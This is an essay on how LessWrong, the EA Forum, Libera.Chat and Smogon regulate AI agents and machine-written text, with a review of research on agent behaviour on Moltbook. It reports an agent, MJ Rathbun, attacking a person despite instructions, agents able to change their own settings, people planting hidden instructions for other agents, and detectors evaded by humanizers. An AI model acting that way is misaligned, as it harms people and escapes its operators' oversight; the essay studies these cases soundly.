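The moderators of r/opensource refused all AI projects to avoid judging them one at a time. Four other communities admit some agents, bots or machine-written text, so they have to decide what conditions to set. Moderators of the discussion forums LessWrong and the EA Forum mostly want readers to know who wrote the text. The chat network Libera.Chat limits where a bot can go and requires a person to be responsible for it. Smogon, a community for competitive Pokémon, is trying to keep software out of the rankings that compare human players.

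### LessWrong: a person has to vouch

LessWrong, a forum for long posts about AI, philosophy and how to reason well, adopted a policy on machine-written text in March 2025. Part of the policy is addressed to AI agents. They can type text, click the Submit button and be coauthors, but the primary author must be a human with an existing account who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouches for the result.

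An agent's posts have to meet the same standard as those of a person who writes with AI help. In 2025 that meant adding significant value beyond what the model produced, leaving out anything the author hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoiding the stock style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, authors had to spend at least one minute per 50 words. First-time writers can't use AI text at all, so an operator can't open a new account and let an agent post from it.

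The policy's one exception lets an agent post without a human collaborator if it has information that isn't widely known and "a thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. The agent may do so even if somebody would prefer to keep it secret. The exception is more likely to apply to an agent that is the only copy of itself, that is at or beyond what most experts think AI can do, and whose existence isn't public. These conditions seem to describe a whistleblower inside an AI company. An agent that isn't sure whether it qualifies should contact a moderator.

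The exception removes the policy's main safeguard, a person who takes responsibility for the text. Moderators can't check what an agent believes, and an operator could tell an ordinary agent to claim that it qualifies. The risk is probably small, because such a claim would attract a lot of attention and moderators could still remove the post. One member wanted to widen the exception to cover posts that would benefit animals or AI systems. Another replied that it already covered most of those posts, since many people care about animals and would benefit too.

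LessWrong revised the policy in March 2026 but left the part on agents unchanged. The moderators had found that the rule against writing in an AI assistant's style amounted to a ban on AI text. LessWrong admitted enforcing it "mostly consistently" on new users and "very inconsistently" on established ones. Authors now have to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a block labelled with the model's name. This includes text that a person edited after a model wrote it. Light editing by a model and help with research don't require a label.

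A detector scans the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold. Moderators extended these rejections to established users and said they would lower the threshold.

LessWrong's moderators based the new rules on an argument that a model's text isn't testimony. Asking an author why they are so confident about something doesn't help if they never wrote the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't confident. This is a problem whether or not models have minds, because someone or something other than the author produced the words. A moderator added that LessWrong authors often write things like "I was surprised by X". If a model made up the surprise, editing the sentence won't make it true. The same was true of the life stories on r/changemyview, though the LessWrong authors are at least describing their own views.

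Several established authors dictate rough drafts, have a model tidy them and edit the result. One worried that the new rules would have required the label on several popular posts, and that readers would take it as a sign to skip them. Moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector had scored them all zero. The answer was sensible, but the author had read the written rule correctly. Under that rule, editing is acceptable unless a model "substantially" changed the text, and a footnote defines the word as "We'll know it when we see it." Authors who didn't see the moderators' reply in the comments could easily label too much.

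The same author suggested a simpler test of whether you stand by a post as much as if you had written every word. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard but didn't trust people to apply it to themselves. New users often got it wrong, and so did a fair number of high-karma members.

The blocks are easy to miss. They use a different typeface, but some readers couldn't tell where the AI text ended. One thought only the paragraph next to the model's name was AI-written. A moderator said the design was meant to let curious readers find out where the text came from, not to keep reminding everyone. Another moderator would have made the blocks look like quotations, so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for the author's words. LessWrong's argument about testimony supports the second design, because a reader who misses the label will still take the text as the author's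 testimony.

One member proposed giving each model its own account, with karma to gain or lose, rather than treating it as somebody's tool. But thousands of operators use the same model, and a good record earned under one operator's instructions would be weak evidence of what the model would post under another's. LessWrong's revision instead made it easier for agents to work under a person. An author can share a link that lets an agent edit a draft, or one that lets it only comment and suggest edits for the author to accept.

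### The EA Forum: from self-disclosure to automatic labels

The EA Forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It first relied on authors to disclose at the top of a post that a model had written the text. In a second version of the policy, dated 3 July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) reported two problems with this. People who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures that nobody had asked for, and low-effort generated posts began with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text.

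A reader blamed the needless disclosures on the forum's default warning box, which seemed to have scared people into reporting every use of AI. A conscientious author who isn't sure whether grammar help counts will probably mention it, but an author who has barely read a generated post can easily claim to have edited it heavily, and readers can't check. Some authors who made that claim may have believed it, given how badly LessWrong's members judged their own posts.

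Together, the two errors can make disclosures almost useless to readers. Suppose that 20 of every 100 posts are mostly machine-written and that 15 of those carry a disclosure. If 40 of the 80 human-written posts also carry one, only 27% of the posts with disclosures are mostly machine-written, compared with 20% of all posts. The wording of a disclosure might help readers tell the two kinds of post apart, but authors with the most to hide choose the most reassuring wording.

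The forum's moderators had privately used the detector Pangram to decide whether a post needed a disclosure. In July they began using its scores to label posts automatically, and authors no longer had to disclose anything themselves. A post gets either no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Each label covers a band of scores, so a small error in the score usually doesn't change the label. According to the policy, which doesn't give the cut-offs, moderators set them to allow "some underreporting", so posts with a little AI writing may go unlabelled.

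Authors can see a post's label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds for Pangram to run. If they disagree with the label, they can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. The preview keeps authors from being surprised by a label, but someone trying to hide generated text can also use it to keep rewording a post until the label disappears.

The moderators called Pangram "remarkably accurate", but they gave no figures and usually couldn't know for certain who had written a post. Desai and colleagues' tests are better evidence of its accuracy, at least for text written entirely by a model. Their documents were closer in length to forum posts than to Hacker News comments. But in Karr and colleagues' tests, a humanizer defeated an earlier version of Pangram, so the labels will probably catch careless authors more often than determined ones. The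 labels also apply only to posts, so they don't help with agents that comment.

Even an accurate label describes only the prose. Before the change, two members argued over whether the prose was the right thing to measure. One said that an author could do more damage by repeating a model's faulty research in their own words than by letting a model phrase ideas they had checked. The other wanted to know whose words they were reading, because talking to another person was half the point of the forum. That member thought votes could deal with bad research, since readers can judge an argument by reading it but can't tell who wrote it. The new labels give the second member most of what they wanted, but the first still has to check the research.

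The policy describes itself as a "liberal" middle course between banning generated text and leaving everything to votes. A ban would hurt writers who find models helpful. Votes alone would waste readers' time, because a generated post can look worthwhile until someone has read enough to see that it contains no ideas. A label carries no penalty in itself. Moderators move bad posts off the front page, and they can ban a member who feeds popular posts to a model and publishes its replies to build a reputation. They would treat that as spam, whether an agent did it or a person did it by hand.

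### Libera.Chat: judging the software

Libera.Chat hosts chat rooms for free and open-source software projects. In November 2024 it published voluntary guidelines on language models, which asked people to make sure that nobody was talking to a model without knowing it. Binding rules followed in May 2026 after a unanimous vote. *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026) gives their full text.

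Any bot on Libera.Chat must be clearly labeled and provide a way to find the person who runs it. That person must be reachable on the network and can't be someone it has banned. A bot can't administer itself or run other bots. It may join a channel only with the permission of the channel's moderators, and its operator must request that permission personally, without having the bot or a language model do it.

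The rules for language models are stricter. Every channel is closed to them by default, and telling people about a model after it has joined doesn't count as getting permission. Moderators who agree to admit one must say so in the channel's topic or entry message, and the model's messages must be clearly marked. The policy also treats any processing of a channel's conversation by a model as public logging, which needs permission beforehand. It makes no exception for models that run on somebody's own computer, because nobody else can verify that the text stays there.

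The operator, or someone who has agreed to stand in, must also be present in every channel the bot joins, using their own chat client. This gives members someone to complain to, but it doesn't guarantee supervision, because a client can stay connected while its owner is asleep.

The most unusual rule is Libera.Chat's assumption that a model is "capable of spuriously taking any action that the bot software allows", whatever instructions the operator has given it. The rules also forbid agents from joining channels uninvited, so staff can refuse software that lets the model join channels, even before the agent has done anything wrong. This excludes a good deal of software.

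For example, a program might pass questions from one channel to a model and post the answers there. The model could give a rude or mistaken answer, but it couldn't enter another channel, because the program has no command for that. An OpenClaw agent with full control of a computer could, even if its operator had told it not to. It might obey for months, but MJ Rathbun's instructions didn't stop it from attacking Shambaugh, and staff don't have to rely on an agent's obedience.

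Libera.Chat's policy also excludes well-behaved agents. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* now describes the policy as broadly incompatible with agentic frameworks, which it defines as software that lets a model act without a human starting the action. Staff are especially worried about agents that can change their own settings, as MJ Rathbun could. So the network admits bots that use language models, on conditions, but very few AI agents.

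Operators were slow to accept this. According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), people kept connecting agents built on OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes. Several operators had sent emails suggesting that they knew about the policy but thought it didn't cover their software.

Their reading is understandable, because the policy never states in one sentence that agents can't connect. An operator has to infer this from the assumption about what models can do, the ban on joining without permission and the power of staff to refuse risky software. The section on language models also begins by permitting bots that use them. Somebody who had told an agent to stay in one channel could honestly believe that the agent complied with the policy.

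Attendees at the July meeting considered naming the forbidden programs but decided against it. Staff had left out examples because they believed that agents and their operators tend to look for themselves in a list and assume they are exempt if they aren't on it. If the policy named OpenClaw, for example, someone running Hermes might stop reading. The minutes record no test of this belief, but new agent programs appear often enough that any list would soon be out of date.

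But leaving out examples had also confused people, so the meeting agreed to add an explanation to the FAQ and to reconsider the policy in January 2027. The FAQ's wording avoids both problems fairly well. It doesn't name any program, but operators can check their own by asking whether the model can act when no human has told it to.

### A tag for bots

The July meeting also discussed a machine-readable tag. On a chat network, a bot can set a "bot mode" that marks it as automated and tags each of its messages, so other people's software can display or filter them differently. Attendees quickly leaned towards requiring this mode for bots that post a model's text, but they couldn't agree on whether to require it for every bot. Some preferred a strong recommendation, others said nobody could enforce one, and nobody much liked a rule that staff would deliberately enforce only weakly. They postponed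 this decision until January 2027 too.

The tag itself came earlier. Late in 2026, a staff member who writes as She announced in *New And Upcoming Features* that bot mode was live and that Libera.Chat "highly" recommended it for all bots. A bot has to set it before joining a channel and can't change it while there. Channel moderators can also turn on a restriction that keeps tagged bots out unless the moderators have made an exception for them, so everyone can be reasonably sure that a tagged bot in a restricted channel was let in. The restriction also stops tagged bots from posting without a further permission.

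The restriction has no effect on an agent that doesn't set the tag, because the network treats it like a person. Like Reddit's [App] label, the tag depends on the operator's honesty, but here setting it can get the bot shut out. The tag also doesn't show who runs the bot, so operators still have to provide that separately. It does let a channel that welcomes two or three bots keep out other bots that set the tag, without a moderator having to watch for them.

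### Smogon: rankings meant to compare people

Smogon's members play Pokémon battles on Pokémon Showdown, a simulator. Players move up a public ranking, called a ladder, when they win and down when they lose. Strong bots now play there too, and they don't need a language model. *(Re-)Introducing Foul Play* presents a bot that chooses its moves by searching through possible ones and peaked at number 4 on one ladder. The bot is not an AI agent, but an agent that played as well would cause the same trouble.

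Ladders of this kind use Elo ratings, as chess does. The winner of a game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time. Losing to a bot lowers a player's rating just as losing to a person does, so the ladder ranks people and programs together. If everybody met the bots equally often, the order among the people would mostly survive, though bots would hold some of the top places.

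Passing off a bot's results as one's own is more serious. Before banning a Pokémon that may be too powerful, Smogon often holds a vote among players who have done well enough on the ladder. In *Ladder Bots and Usage-Based Tiering*, a policy discussion on the site's forum, a member warned that people could have a bot qualify for them. Like points on Stack Overflow, a ladder rating unlocks privileges, so a false rating can give someone a vote they didn't earn.

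Bots also distort the figures that decide which Pokémon people can use. Smogon sorts Pokémon into tiers by how often they appear on players' teams. A Pokémon goes into the top tier, OverUsed, if it appears on at least about 4.52% of teams, which gives a player an even chance of meeting it within 15 battles. People who play in lower tiers can then no longer use it.

Suppose a ladder has 100,000 games in a month, so 200,000 teams, and people use a certain Pokémon on 8,000 of them, or 4%. A bot that plays 40 games a day and always uses it adds 1,200 more. That raises its usage to 4.6%, which is enough for one bot to move the Pokémon up a tier for everyone. Smogon gives more weight to teams with higher ratings, so a strong bot would need fewer games.

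Members said something like this had happened with a Pokémon called Excadrill, which one bot had pushed to OverUsed status. They also complained that people who ran bots could see the teams of everyone their bots played, so players preparing for a tournament could no longer test their teams in private. They said some bots climbed the rankings by taking as long as possible over every turn until their opponents gave up.

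One participant in *Ladder Bots and Usage-Based Tiering* thought the problem was overblown. They argued that, apart from bots that stall, a bot does nothing that a group of people sharing an account couldn't do, and that if it wins many difficult games with an odd team, perhaps other players should learn from it. They added that people had skewed the usage figures before there were good bots, sometimes in organised campaigns and once because a single player kept using the same Pokémon. The argument is fair for individual games but weaker for the usage figures, which rely on each person being able to play only so many games. A program that can play continuously can influence them as much as dozens of people.

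The simulator's staff had already told members that they couldn't ban all bots. Some people proposed basing the tiers on tournaments instead. Finchinator, who leads the OverUsed tier, calculated that this would use less than 2% of the present sample, which a few hundred people could then manipulate. Finchinator proposed letting a tier's leader publicly veto a change if an administrator approved and there was evidence that bots had caused it. Another member suggested counting only games from players who had linked a Smogon account. Moderators would then not have to hunt for bots, although one person could still link several accounts.

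Smogon announced its first rules for bots in October 2026. *Initial policy on bots* says that "bots are inevitable" and that working with the people who build them is better than driving them into hiding. Anyone who runs a bot will have to register it or risk a ban. Smogon plans to use the registry to protect voting requirements, usage figures and ordinary ladder games. It wants games against bots to be available but optional. Using AI for help during a tournament already counted as "ghosting" (getting outside help), which brings an immediate ban.

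The registry wasn't open yet, and according to the announcement it "doesn't solve any immediate issues". It will help the tiers only if Smogon can leave registered bots out of the usage figures. In the earlier discussion, staff had rejected removing accounts from those figures afterwards, and members complained that only one volunteer could change the scripts that produced them. Developers who want a fair test for their bots have good reason to register, since they would get willing opponents and protection from a ban, but someone who wants to use bots to push a Pokémon up a tier has good reason not to.

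### Who acts, what they check and what a breach costs

| Community | Who has to act first | What the community checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | A human author, who vouches for the post and labels a model's text | The prose outside labelled blocks, with a detector | The site rejects the post |
| EA Forum | Nobody, unless an author disputes a label | The prose of each post, with a detector | The post gets a label, and a poor one loses its place on the front page |
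| Libera.Chat | The bot's operator, who asks permission, and the channel's moderators, who give it | What the software allows a model to do | Staff can refuse it access |
| Smogon | The person running the bot, who registers it | Whether the bot is in the registry | A ban |

The detectors at LessWrong and the EA Forum can catch an author who doesn't disclose using a model. Smogon's registry can't detect unregistered bots, so the threat of a ban will be only as effective as Smogon's ability to find them. Games may provide more evidence than a short comment would, because every move and its timing pass through the simulator. But a banned operator can start again under another account.

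Libera.Chat has a different advantage, because its staff can apply the rule once they know what software is running, without having to prove that a model wrote a particular message. They still have to find out what is running, and the operators who wrote to them in good faith made that much easier than a secretive operator would.

LessWrong, Libera.Chat and the EA Forum would each have treated TomWikiAssist differently. On LessWrong, Bryan Jacobs would have had to work on the agent's articles and vouch for them under his own established account. Libera.Chat would have refused it entry because it could act without a person starting each action. The EA Forum might have published a competent article from it with the label "~Entirely AI Written". Readers would have learned from the label how much of the prose came from a model, but not whom to ask about a wrong citation.

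## Moltbook: whether human norms work among agents

Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026, is supposed to be for AI agents only, whereas Libera.Chat keeps out nearly all of them. Human norms work partly because members mind being corrected in public or criticised behind their backs. Researchers can use Moltbook to study whether correction and criticism have any effect on agents.

### A copy of Reddit for agents

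Matt Schlicht created Moltbook by directing an AI assistant, and says he wrote none of the code. The site copies Reddit's design, with threaded comments, votes, karma and topic communities called submolts. Meta bought it on 10 March. In June the site listed nearly 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them human-verified.

A person signs an agent up by pointing it to a public file of registration instructions, then claiming the agent in a post on social media. The agent then visits on a timer, reads the feed and decides whether to post, comment or vote. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. TomWikiAssist posted on Moltbook about its dispute with Wikipedia's editors.

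### People posing as agents

Moltbook has to detect people posing as agents, the reverse of Reddit's problem. At first it didn't check that a poster was an agent, and anyone with an agent's access key could post in that agent's name. Within days, security researchers found an unsecured database that exposed about 1.5 million keys. It also showed that roughly 17,000 people owned all the agents, an average of 88 each. WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, reported that some people had got around the bots-only rule and could post or upvote whatever they liked.

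In February Moltbook added a test meant to exclude humans. Before posting, an agent has to solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle written in garbled text, faster than most people could read it. A person can get around this with a script that sends the puzzle to a language model. Passing the test therefore shows only that a model was available, much as passing Reddit's passkey check shows only that somebody was there to unlock a phone. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people bypassed verification to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other people's agents.

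The test has also stopped an account that was almost certainly automated. Lewis (2026) notes in *Autoreflection* that Moltbook briefly suspended an agent called eudaemon_0 for failing it. The account had posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two of more than 700 characters each that appeared less than a millisecond apart.

*The Moltbook Illusion* tried to estimate how many accounts people were steering from the timing of their posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. For each account, the paper divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. It treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five or more posts needed to be included. Of those, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced,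 with the rest in between. These percentages count each account equally, regardless of how much it posted.

A single interruption can change an account's category. If an agent normally posts every four hours, but one of its first six gaps lasts 24 hours because its owner's laptop was off, its score comes out just above 1 and the paper would class it as human-influenced. Lewis makes the same point about agents that respond to mentions or run out of paid computing. Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, since *When Agents Talk* points out that operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics.

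The paper had no accounts known for certain to be controlled by a person or by an agent, so it checked its method against an outage in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. It reports that irregular accounts came back first and treats this as confirmation of the method. But elsewhere it says that timer-driven agents resumed first because they didn't need reconnecting. The length of the outage is also unclear, because the paper calls it 44 hours but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart. The 54.8% is best read as the share of active accounts that didn't post at regular intervals, an unknown portion of which were controlled by people.

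### Agents that object to spam

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents through the site's first month, which saw about a million posts and three million comments. They looked for norms in the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. Within each submolt, they grouped similar posts, then asked a language model whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. At least one group showed a clear norm in 130 of the submolts (69%).

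Similarity among a group's ten most typical posts is weak evidence of a norm, because such posts will nearly always resemble each other. A norm also requires some members to think that breaking the pattern is wrong, and agents that have all read the same instruction file may write alike without minding when another agent writes differently.

Feng and colleagues provide better evidence on objections. In February, agents flooded Moltbook with posts that contained only machine-readable orders to create a crypto token. These made up 57% of that month's posts and 96% on the worst day. They reached 47 of the 160 larger submolts that had nothing to do with tokens. Agents in those 160 submolts wrote 886 posts about the flood in ordinary language, 305 of them complaints. One said there were "zero actual conversations". Some of the complaints came from submolts that the spam hadn't reached.

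Agents do complain when others spam a forum, but they posted only about one complaint for every 2,000 spam posts, and 26 of the 47 affected submolts had none. Feng and colleagues had no human forum with similar levels of spam for comparison. They also didn't test whether any spammer stopped, and a program that only posts token orders doesn't need to read complaints.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts telling other agents to do something risky were more likely than other posts to draw replies enforcing a norm. The paper does not establish whether those replies changed what any agent did next.

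A human community could benefit from agents that notice spam and bad advice, provided that moderators don't count agents' objections the way they count people's. Thirty people who complain about a post have each cared enough to spend a minute on it, but thirty agents might be following one operator's instructions.

### What happens after a challenge

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied how authors respond to criticism. They matched five submolts with similar subreddits, such as Moltbook's philosophy community with r/philosophy, and used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots were common. They searched for replies containing challenges such as "source?" or "that's wrong", then checked whether the criticised author repaired the point by clarifying it, correcting it, apologising and adjusting it, or supplying evidence.

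| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges that drew any reply | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Challenges after which the author returned | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| Challenges after which the author returned and made a substantive repair | 0.4% | 34.4% |

The last row relies on GPT-5.4's judgement of 1,005 challenges on Moltbook and 500 on Reddit. The Moltbook figure represents just four cases.

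Only 22% of the replies that the search identified as challenges on Moltbook were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this still leaves an 11-fold gap in the second row, down from about 33-fold. The gap also remained when the researchers used only each subreddit's first six months, so Moltbook being newer doesn't explain it.

Many agents that appear to ignore criticism may never have seen it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by generating 48,000 replies with four models. Phrases typical of repair appeared in 7.8% of GPT-5.4's replies when it wasn't shown the text of a challenge, and in 40.9% when it was. Showing it an uncritical comment of the same length on a related topic made no difference.

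An operator can also tell an agent to return to its conversations. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook and instructed them to begin every session by checking notifications and replying to comments on their posts. MJ Rathbun set itself reminders to check for replies, and TomWikiAssist answered Wikipedia's editors at length. Human communities shouldn't expect agents to be as silent as they were on Moltbook, and may well get agents that answer everything.

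Communities can therefore reasonably require agents that join to read the replies to their posts. That would stop agents from leaving replies unanswered, but a good reply doesn't guarantee better conduct. MJ Rathbun apologised to Scott Shambaugh but left the attack online. An agent can also admit a mistake well and then repeat it in its next session if its software saved no note of the exchange.

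Public correction would then lose its main function, changing the member's behavior. It would still warn readers, as it did when members of the Usenet cat group objected to the advice about hydrogen peroxide. But the patient, private explanation that Wikipedia recommends for newcomers would have little effect on such an agent. An editor would do better to write to the operator and then judge the agent by its next ten edits rather than by its promises.

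Some agents do pick up ideas from others. Lewis describes AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, which introduced other agents to the contrast between *ikhlas* (acting sincerely) and *riya* (acting for show). Within hours, eudaemon_0 was using both words to discuss its own behaviour. But adopting new words is much easier than changing habits, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign that taking part in Moltbook changed agents in general.

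### Votes and gossip

The evidence on whether votes influence agents is mixed. Feng and colleagues compared what 9,214 agents wrote before and after their most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71% wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions, which the researchers attributed to the upvotes. But agents were drifting from their self-descriptions during their first week anyway, and the February token flood could have had the same effect on any agent that joined in. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that feedback did not lead agents to adapt.

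If votes don't influence agents, a site like Stack Overflow can't rely on downvotes to change how they behave. It can still withhold editing privileges from accounts with too few points, since that restriction works even if the agent doesn't respond to votes.

Gossip lets people learn whom to distrust without being cheated themselves, so it spreads reputations that scores don't record. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* defined gossip as talk that judges a specific person or agent who isn't part of the conversation. The paper compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. It avoided Reddit because Moltbook is a copy of Reddit, and agents might imitate how people talk there. One drawback of using PTT is that its posts are in Mandarin, while the Moltbook posts are in English.

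In random samples of 1,500 posts from each site, 2.3% of Moltbook posts and 13.8% of PTT posts contained gossip, leaving out talk about human celebrities. More than half of the Moltbook sample was token spam. Without the spam, Moltbook's rate rises to 5.3%. Gossip was therefore 6 times rarer among agents with spam included, and 2.6 times rarer without it.

The replies differed too. On both sites the first reply usually agreed with the gossip, but somebody disputed it in 65% of PTT threads and only 21% of Moltbook threads. Moltbook's threads were shorter, which gave dissenters less room, but the first replies also differed, with 26% challenging the gossip on PTT and 7% on Moltbook. The Moltbook figures come from only 61 threads. A language model did the coding, and after the researchers corrected for its errors against two human annotators, the share of threads with a challenge was between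 1.5 and 3.6 times as high on PTT as on Moltbook.

Agents rarely gossip, but that probably matters little on a forum they share with people, because the people will. Agents' lack of dissent could matter more. If agents write most of the early replies to an unfair accusation, the accused member may face what looks like a unanimous crowd. This would be worst on forums without a rule against public accusations.

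Gossip restrains a member only if they hear about it and care. Lewis reports one case where an agent, eudaemon_0, acted as if it cared. Another agent, SHAKEAI, falsely announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with SHAKEAI's project. Six minutes later eudaemon_0 denied it and told readers to "check the author field before you trust the content." It found the claim because it regularly surveyed the feed for a public bulletin, so the response depended heavily on its setup. The denial also doesn't show that eudaemon_0 would behave well to protect its reputation. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* didn't test whether agents behaved differently after others criticised them.

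### Accounts that post everywhere

Many norms are specific to one community, and people learn them by spending time there. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with subreddits of the same name over the same two weeks. The communities covered consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and, in "offmychest", personal troubles. The sample had 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit.

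On Moltbook, 34% of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit's users. Part of this gap exists because the five communities made up a much larger share of Moltbook than of Reddit. Activity was also more concentrated on Moltbook, where the busiest 1% of accounts wrote 48% of the text, compared with 13.5% on Reddit. One Moltbook agent posted 4,219 times.

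This mixing made the communities sound alike. A program trained to guess which of five communities a text came from was right 60% of the time on Moltbook and 74% on Reddit. When Goyal and colleagues kept only accounts that posted in a single community, Moltbook's figure rose to 80%, higher than Reddit's. Agents' writing can therefore differ from one community to another, and the communities sounded alike mostly because the same accounts wrote the same way in all of them.

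That is encouraging for human communities, because it is easier to limit where an agent posts than to change how it writes. Libera.Chat already requires permission for each channel. Limiting posts per account would help with agents that post constantly, though an operator could get around the limit by using more accounts.

Goyal and colleagues compared how the two sites used the same important words, such as "grief" and "anxiety", and found the largest difference in meaning in offmychest. Across the five communities, agents' posts used "I" 72% less often than people's. So an agent on a human support forum might be easier to spot than the opioid-recovery study suggested, unless its operator had told it to write about itself.

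The study also complicates the earlier evidence that strangers who use the same model can look like one person. A program given ten texts from each of 50 busy accounts named the right author 80% of the time on Moltbook and 30% on Reddit. Agents with different instructions can evidently have very distinct styles. This would help moderators recognise a banned agent that returned under a new name with the same instructions, but not one whose operator had rewritten them. The test didn't look for accounts with a shared owner.

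*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), another comparison with Reddit, found that the names of Moltbook's communities matched their content less and less over time, and that agents mostly posted comments without getting one back. Other papers also found little reciprocity. The share of exchanges that went both ways was 1.1% in *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2.9% in *MoltNet* and 4.1% in *Agents in the Wild*, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks, according to *The Moltbook Illusion*. In Friedman and Resnick's model, members who rarely meet twice can still keep each other honest, but only if they know how a stranger has treated others.

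### From Moltbook to a mixed forum

These results all describe Moltbook accounts, which don't correspond exactly to AI agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some of the content may come from people imitating agents. If people wrote many of the complaints about token spam, those complaints would be weaker evidence that agents object to bad behaviour. The low rate of return after a challenge would be harder to attribute to human authors, since people return to arguments fairly often.

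Agents may also behave alike because they were given the same instructions. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that they post about something they had helped "your human" with. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, "my human" and similar phrases appeared in 17% of content before the February outage. Someone who hadn't seen the file might have taken this for a custom the agents had developed together. Shared models could have a similar effect. They also complicate the measurements, because the model that labelled the gossip may belong to the same family as the models behind some of the agents that wrote it.

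Spam affects almost every percentage measured on Moltbook. Even after *Do AI Agents Gossip?* removed the main token channels, token posts made up 57% of its random sample, and nearly half of the replies it coded in gossip threads were off-topic, advertising or deleted. A reply surrounded by advertisements is less likely to get an answer, whether an agent or a human wrote it. A well-moderated human forum would have much less spam.

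The data in the four main studies also end by mid-March 2026. Newer models may respond to criticism differently, and operators have had months to improve how their agents store notes.

The main limitation of the Moltbook evidence is that it comes from a forum of agents, not one where agents are a minority. In a mostly human forum, people would supply much of the disagreement that Moltbook lacked, and human moderators could remove an agent that didn't improve. Agents might also respond differently to objections from people than to objections from other agents. A community could test whether agents respond to criticism in this setting by admitting a few dozen disclosed agents, showing only half of them the criticism they receive, and counting how often each group repeats mistakes that members have pointed out.

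## What agents and their operators owe by way of disclosure

A community can set conditions only for agents it knows about, so it relies on what operators are willing to reveal. Suppose someone who cares about road safety sets up a noncommercial agent on a town's discussion forum to argue for lower speed limits. The operator could tell the other members that the account is automated, that a model wrote a particular comment, who is responsible for the agent, or whose interests it serves. An operator can disclose any one of these without the others. TomWikiAssist, for example, admitted that it was an AI agent days before it named its operator.

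### What each disclosure is for

Members want to know that an account is automated mainly so they can decide how much effort to put into replying to it. A member might take half an hour to explain to a neighbour how a lower speed limit would delay the buses, hoping to persuade them. If the "neighbour" is an agent, it may no longer have the explanation the next time it runs.

The strongest objection to this label is stigma. Some readers skip anything marked as AI, so a well-researched comment about braking distances might go unread because an agent posted it. That is probably true, but readers are entitled to spend their time as they choose, even if they choose badly. Stigma is a bigger worry for someone with a disability who uses software to draft comments and then approves them. A community can leave that person's account unlabelled and still require a label on agents that post without review.

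A label on the account doesn't show who wrote each comment. The operator might post their own writing through the agent's account, and a person with an ordinary account might paste in a model's text. Readers have most reason to care who wrote a comment when it reports an experience, such as a near miss with a car on Mill Road, as with the life stories on r/changemyview.

Text is hard to label because its authorship is often blurred. If the operator dictates three points, a model turns them into paragraphs and the operator rewrites half the sentences, there is no good answer to whether a machine wrote the result. Authors on the EA Forum and LessWrong often misjudged such cases. But a comment that nobody read before it was posted is easy to label, and most of what an agent posts is like that. Authors of mixed text can also answer narrower questions, such as whether a car on Mill Road really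 nearly hit them.

A community needs to know who is responsible for an agent so that somebody can answer questions, repair damage and switch it off. The main objection is privacy, since someone who uses an agent to campaign in a small town may not want angry drivers to know where they live. A pseudonymous account with an established history usually meets the community's needs, as it does on Wikipedia, or the operator can identify themselves only to the moderators. Neither would have been enough if Scott Shambaugh had wanted to sue the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun. A site could keep operators' legal names on file and release them only to a judge, but the list could leak.

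Members may also want to know whose interests the agent serves. If a maker of speed cameras were paying for it, members would check its accident figures more carefully. Knowing who pays is useful when the agent selects facts, because readers can't see what it left out. The usual objection, that an argument is sound or unsound whoever pays for it, works better for a calculation of braking distances, which anyone can redo.

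Some operators couldn't name an interest that their agent serves, because an agent that writes about whatever it likes doesn't obviously serve anyone. These operators could publish the agent's instructions instead. MJ Rathbun's personality file, which included a line about not standing down, was a better guide to how the agent might behave than its operator's name would have been.

### What is wrong with staying silent

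The moral case for disclosure is that an operator who says nothing, though not lying, benefits from a false belief that one line on the account would correct. On a forum where members expect to meet people, they give strangers patience, explanations and some trust because they assume those strangers are human. The operator knows this, and knows that many members would give an agent less.

The argument that unlabelled agents deceive people depends on what forum members expect. Pseudonyms deceive hardly anyone, because everyone knows that names on a forum may be invented. An unlabelled agent also deceives hardly anyone on a forum that openly welcomes agents. An operator might say that by now all members should expect machines.

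The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reject a similar excuse. People may know that chatbots and agents exist and still not recognise one when they meet it. If members started treating every stranger as a possible machine, this would hurt honest people with true stories to tell.

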